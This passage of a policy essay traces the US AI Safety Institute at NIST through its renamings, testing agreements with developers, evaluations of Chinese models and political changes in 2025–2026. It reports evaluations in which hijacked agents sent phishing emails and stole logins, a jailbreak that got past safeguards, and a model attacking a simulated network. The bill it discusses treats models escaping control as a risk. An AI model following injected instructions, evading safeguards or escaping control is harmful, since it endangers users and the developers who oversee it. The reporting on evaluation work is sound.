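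The bill that Anthropic drafted from these ideas was much milder. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

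Critics compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would introduce audits and transparency reports for leading developers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's version much weaker and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

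Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and rejects it. Cimino is right that the framework had offered enforcement through the courts as one option. But in the framework Anthropic had also warned against "evaluator shopping", the problem Bullock described, and had suggested licensing evaluators or assigning them at random. It had also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as its own proposals. On those points the critics are right that the draft was a retreat. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and told lawmakers that it would rewrite it.

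Anthropic's chief executive took a firmer position the next month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the pace of development. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be a floor, with states free to go further, a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In early December 2026 these were still proposals, and entering a model in NIST's tests was voluntary, as in Anthropic's original plan.

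## The AI Safety Institute at NIST and what became of it

On 30 October 2023, six months after Anthropic's post, President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Within days, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute at NIST. According to the Office of Representative Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), the institute's initial jobs were to write technical guidance on the risks of AI and fund outside research on AI safety.

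### Whether the post led to the institute

Official accounts indicate that the executive order was the immediate cause of the institute's creation. NIST presents the institute as a result of the order in a 2024 press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and Representative Foushee's office says the order itself established it. Anthropic had made the same case for government testing earlier, to Congress in April and to a Commerce Department agency in June. Officials had the opportunity to read it, but that doesn't show that it influenced them.

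Others had more direct access to the White House. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, played an important advisory role in shaping the order, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023). NIST was also an obvious choice for the work, regardless of who argued for it, because Congress had already directed the agency to write the AI Risk Management Framework.

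Anthropic had asked for more funding for NIST's existing AI programmes, but the administration created the institute as a new body instead. If the post had any influence, it was probably on the general idea that the government should test AI models, which many others also supported.

### The House Science Committee's objection

The plan to fund outside research quickly drew objections from members of Congress. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from answering expert criticism. They added that researchers in the field disagreed about its scope and even its definitions. The members wanted NIST to award grants transparently and to hold recipients to the same standards as other federally funded scientists.

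Of the recipients, RAND worried people most. An unnamed AI policy professional, quoted in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, objected that RAND was taking money from both the government and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" for research connected with the institute.

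The committee members agreed with Anthropic that the science was immature but, unlike Anthropic, concluded that NIST should not rush. They warned that good evaluations for successive generations of language models could take years to develop. That is a fair criticism of a "shovel ready" proposal, but an institute that waited for settled methods would have had nothing to report on the models people were already using.

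### Access to models before release

On 29 August 2024, the institute announced its first agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive their major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes also tested a model together before its deployment, and NIST lists this test among the American institute's publications.

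Anthropic wanted a testbed to catch dangerous behaviour before release, and these agreements served that purpose better than NIST's later public leaderboard. But each agreement was a private arrangement with a single company, so developers didn't have to let anyone outside the government see how their models compared with rivals' models.

On 5 May 2026, the institute also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing in updated form (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST said the parties had renegotiated them to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the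 administration's AI plan.

Developers often give the institute versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed. With the safeguards in place, the model might refuse to help with a cyberattack, and the evaluator would learn little about what it could do for someone who bypassed them. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

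### From safety to standards

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, but the institute survived. In February the administration was targeting it in mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Its staff were not invited to that month's international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

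Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive. In March, Anthropic also asked the administration to keep it.

The administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, because its guidance and agreements were voluntary.

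Under Lutnick the institute became the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. The President added to its duties in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. He directed it to assess American and foreign systems, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or foreign influence that came with using a rival country's AI. It was also to publish evaluations of the leading Chinese models.

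### The evaluations of Chinese models

The institute published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that it had built with universities and other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model scored higher than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

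The differences in security were much larger. Many companies use models as agents, which carry out tasks for users, and an attacker can try to hijack an agent by feeding it malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

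When Anthropic warned about DeepSeek six months earlier, it had wanted the government to be able to make this kind of check. Lutnick used the result as promotion, announcing that "American AI dominates". The figures could still be accurate, and outsiders can repeat the tests that used public benchmarks. For the private tests, they have to trust an agency with orders to study America's competitors.

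Later results were less flattering to American companies, which counts somewhat in the institute's favour. In April 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June, was roughly level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numbers inside them so that anyone can download and run them.

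The evaluation of Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what the institute could do at speed. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes tested it together and published preliminary findings on 23 July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model two main tests:

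| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders and had a path built in for the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded company. The evaluators concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone first gave it a way in.

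The comparison with American models may understate how useful a weaker open-weight model is to an attacker. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

### Two directors and little influence

In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had been in the job for four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been an interim one, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's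 director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

The institute also had little influence on the government's most drastic decisions about AI models that year. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before it went offline, but that the results had little effect. The decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

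The government had a team that could measure the models, but it restricted them without relying much on the measurements. Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 of a measurement body with no real connection to policymakers. The outcome is also awkward for the argument Anthropic made in 2023.

Transformer does not blame the staff. It says the institute has some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. The institute's British counterpart has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, and seems to have more influence over its government. OpenAI and Anthropic's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This suggests that the British institute found more, although the American one may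 have found problems that it could not disclose.

The White House gave the institute a larger role in principle. By July it was treating the institute's work as a key way to decide which models represented a step change in ability, according to Derek Johnson of the news site CyberScoop.

### What the institute stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed a new order on AI and security that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the administration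 carried out the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let the institute publish as much as possible. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential, but argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In November, the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

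The institute kept publishing after the reported pause. It released its findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. NIST's list of the institute's publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and a guide to handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The institute published draft guidance on measuring uplift on 24 November.

All the model assessments on the list since June concern Chinese models, probably because the pause applies to the institute's reports on American models but not to its general guidance or its work on foreign competitors. The institute has good reasons to keep some results secret, especially the details of a working cyberattack, but the Kimi K3 assessment shows that it can describe a model's offensive abilities without publishing instructions. Anthropic expected independent testing to increase public trust in AI systems, and testing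 can't do that for American models if the public never learns the results.

### Closer to the White House

The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. It took that name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

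A change in who supervised the institute mattered more. On 12 October, the news site The Information reported that three of the institute's senior officials would report to two White House officials: Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed that Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the institute. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

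The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former government officials, that the administration had recently asked institute officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

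Both views have some merit. Being in the Commerce Department had not protected the institute much, since the administration removed a director and restricted publication while it was there. The institute also had so little influence over the decisions on Mythos and Fable that a closer connection could hardly reduce it. Its findings might well come to matter more inside the government while people outside have less reason to believe them. That would increase government confidence but reduce public trust, and Anthropic had promised both as benefits in 2023.

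Some members of Congress doubt that the institute belongs at NIST. The bill that would establish it in law also calls for a study of moving it elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there. According to Transformer, lawmakers have also discussed the departments of Energy, War and State, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Any of these moves would take the institute further from the measurement scientists who were Anthropic's reason for choosing NIST.
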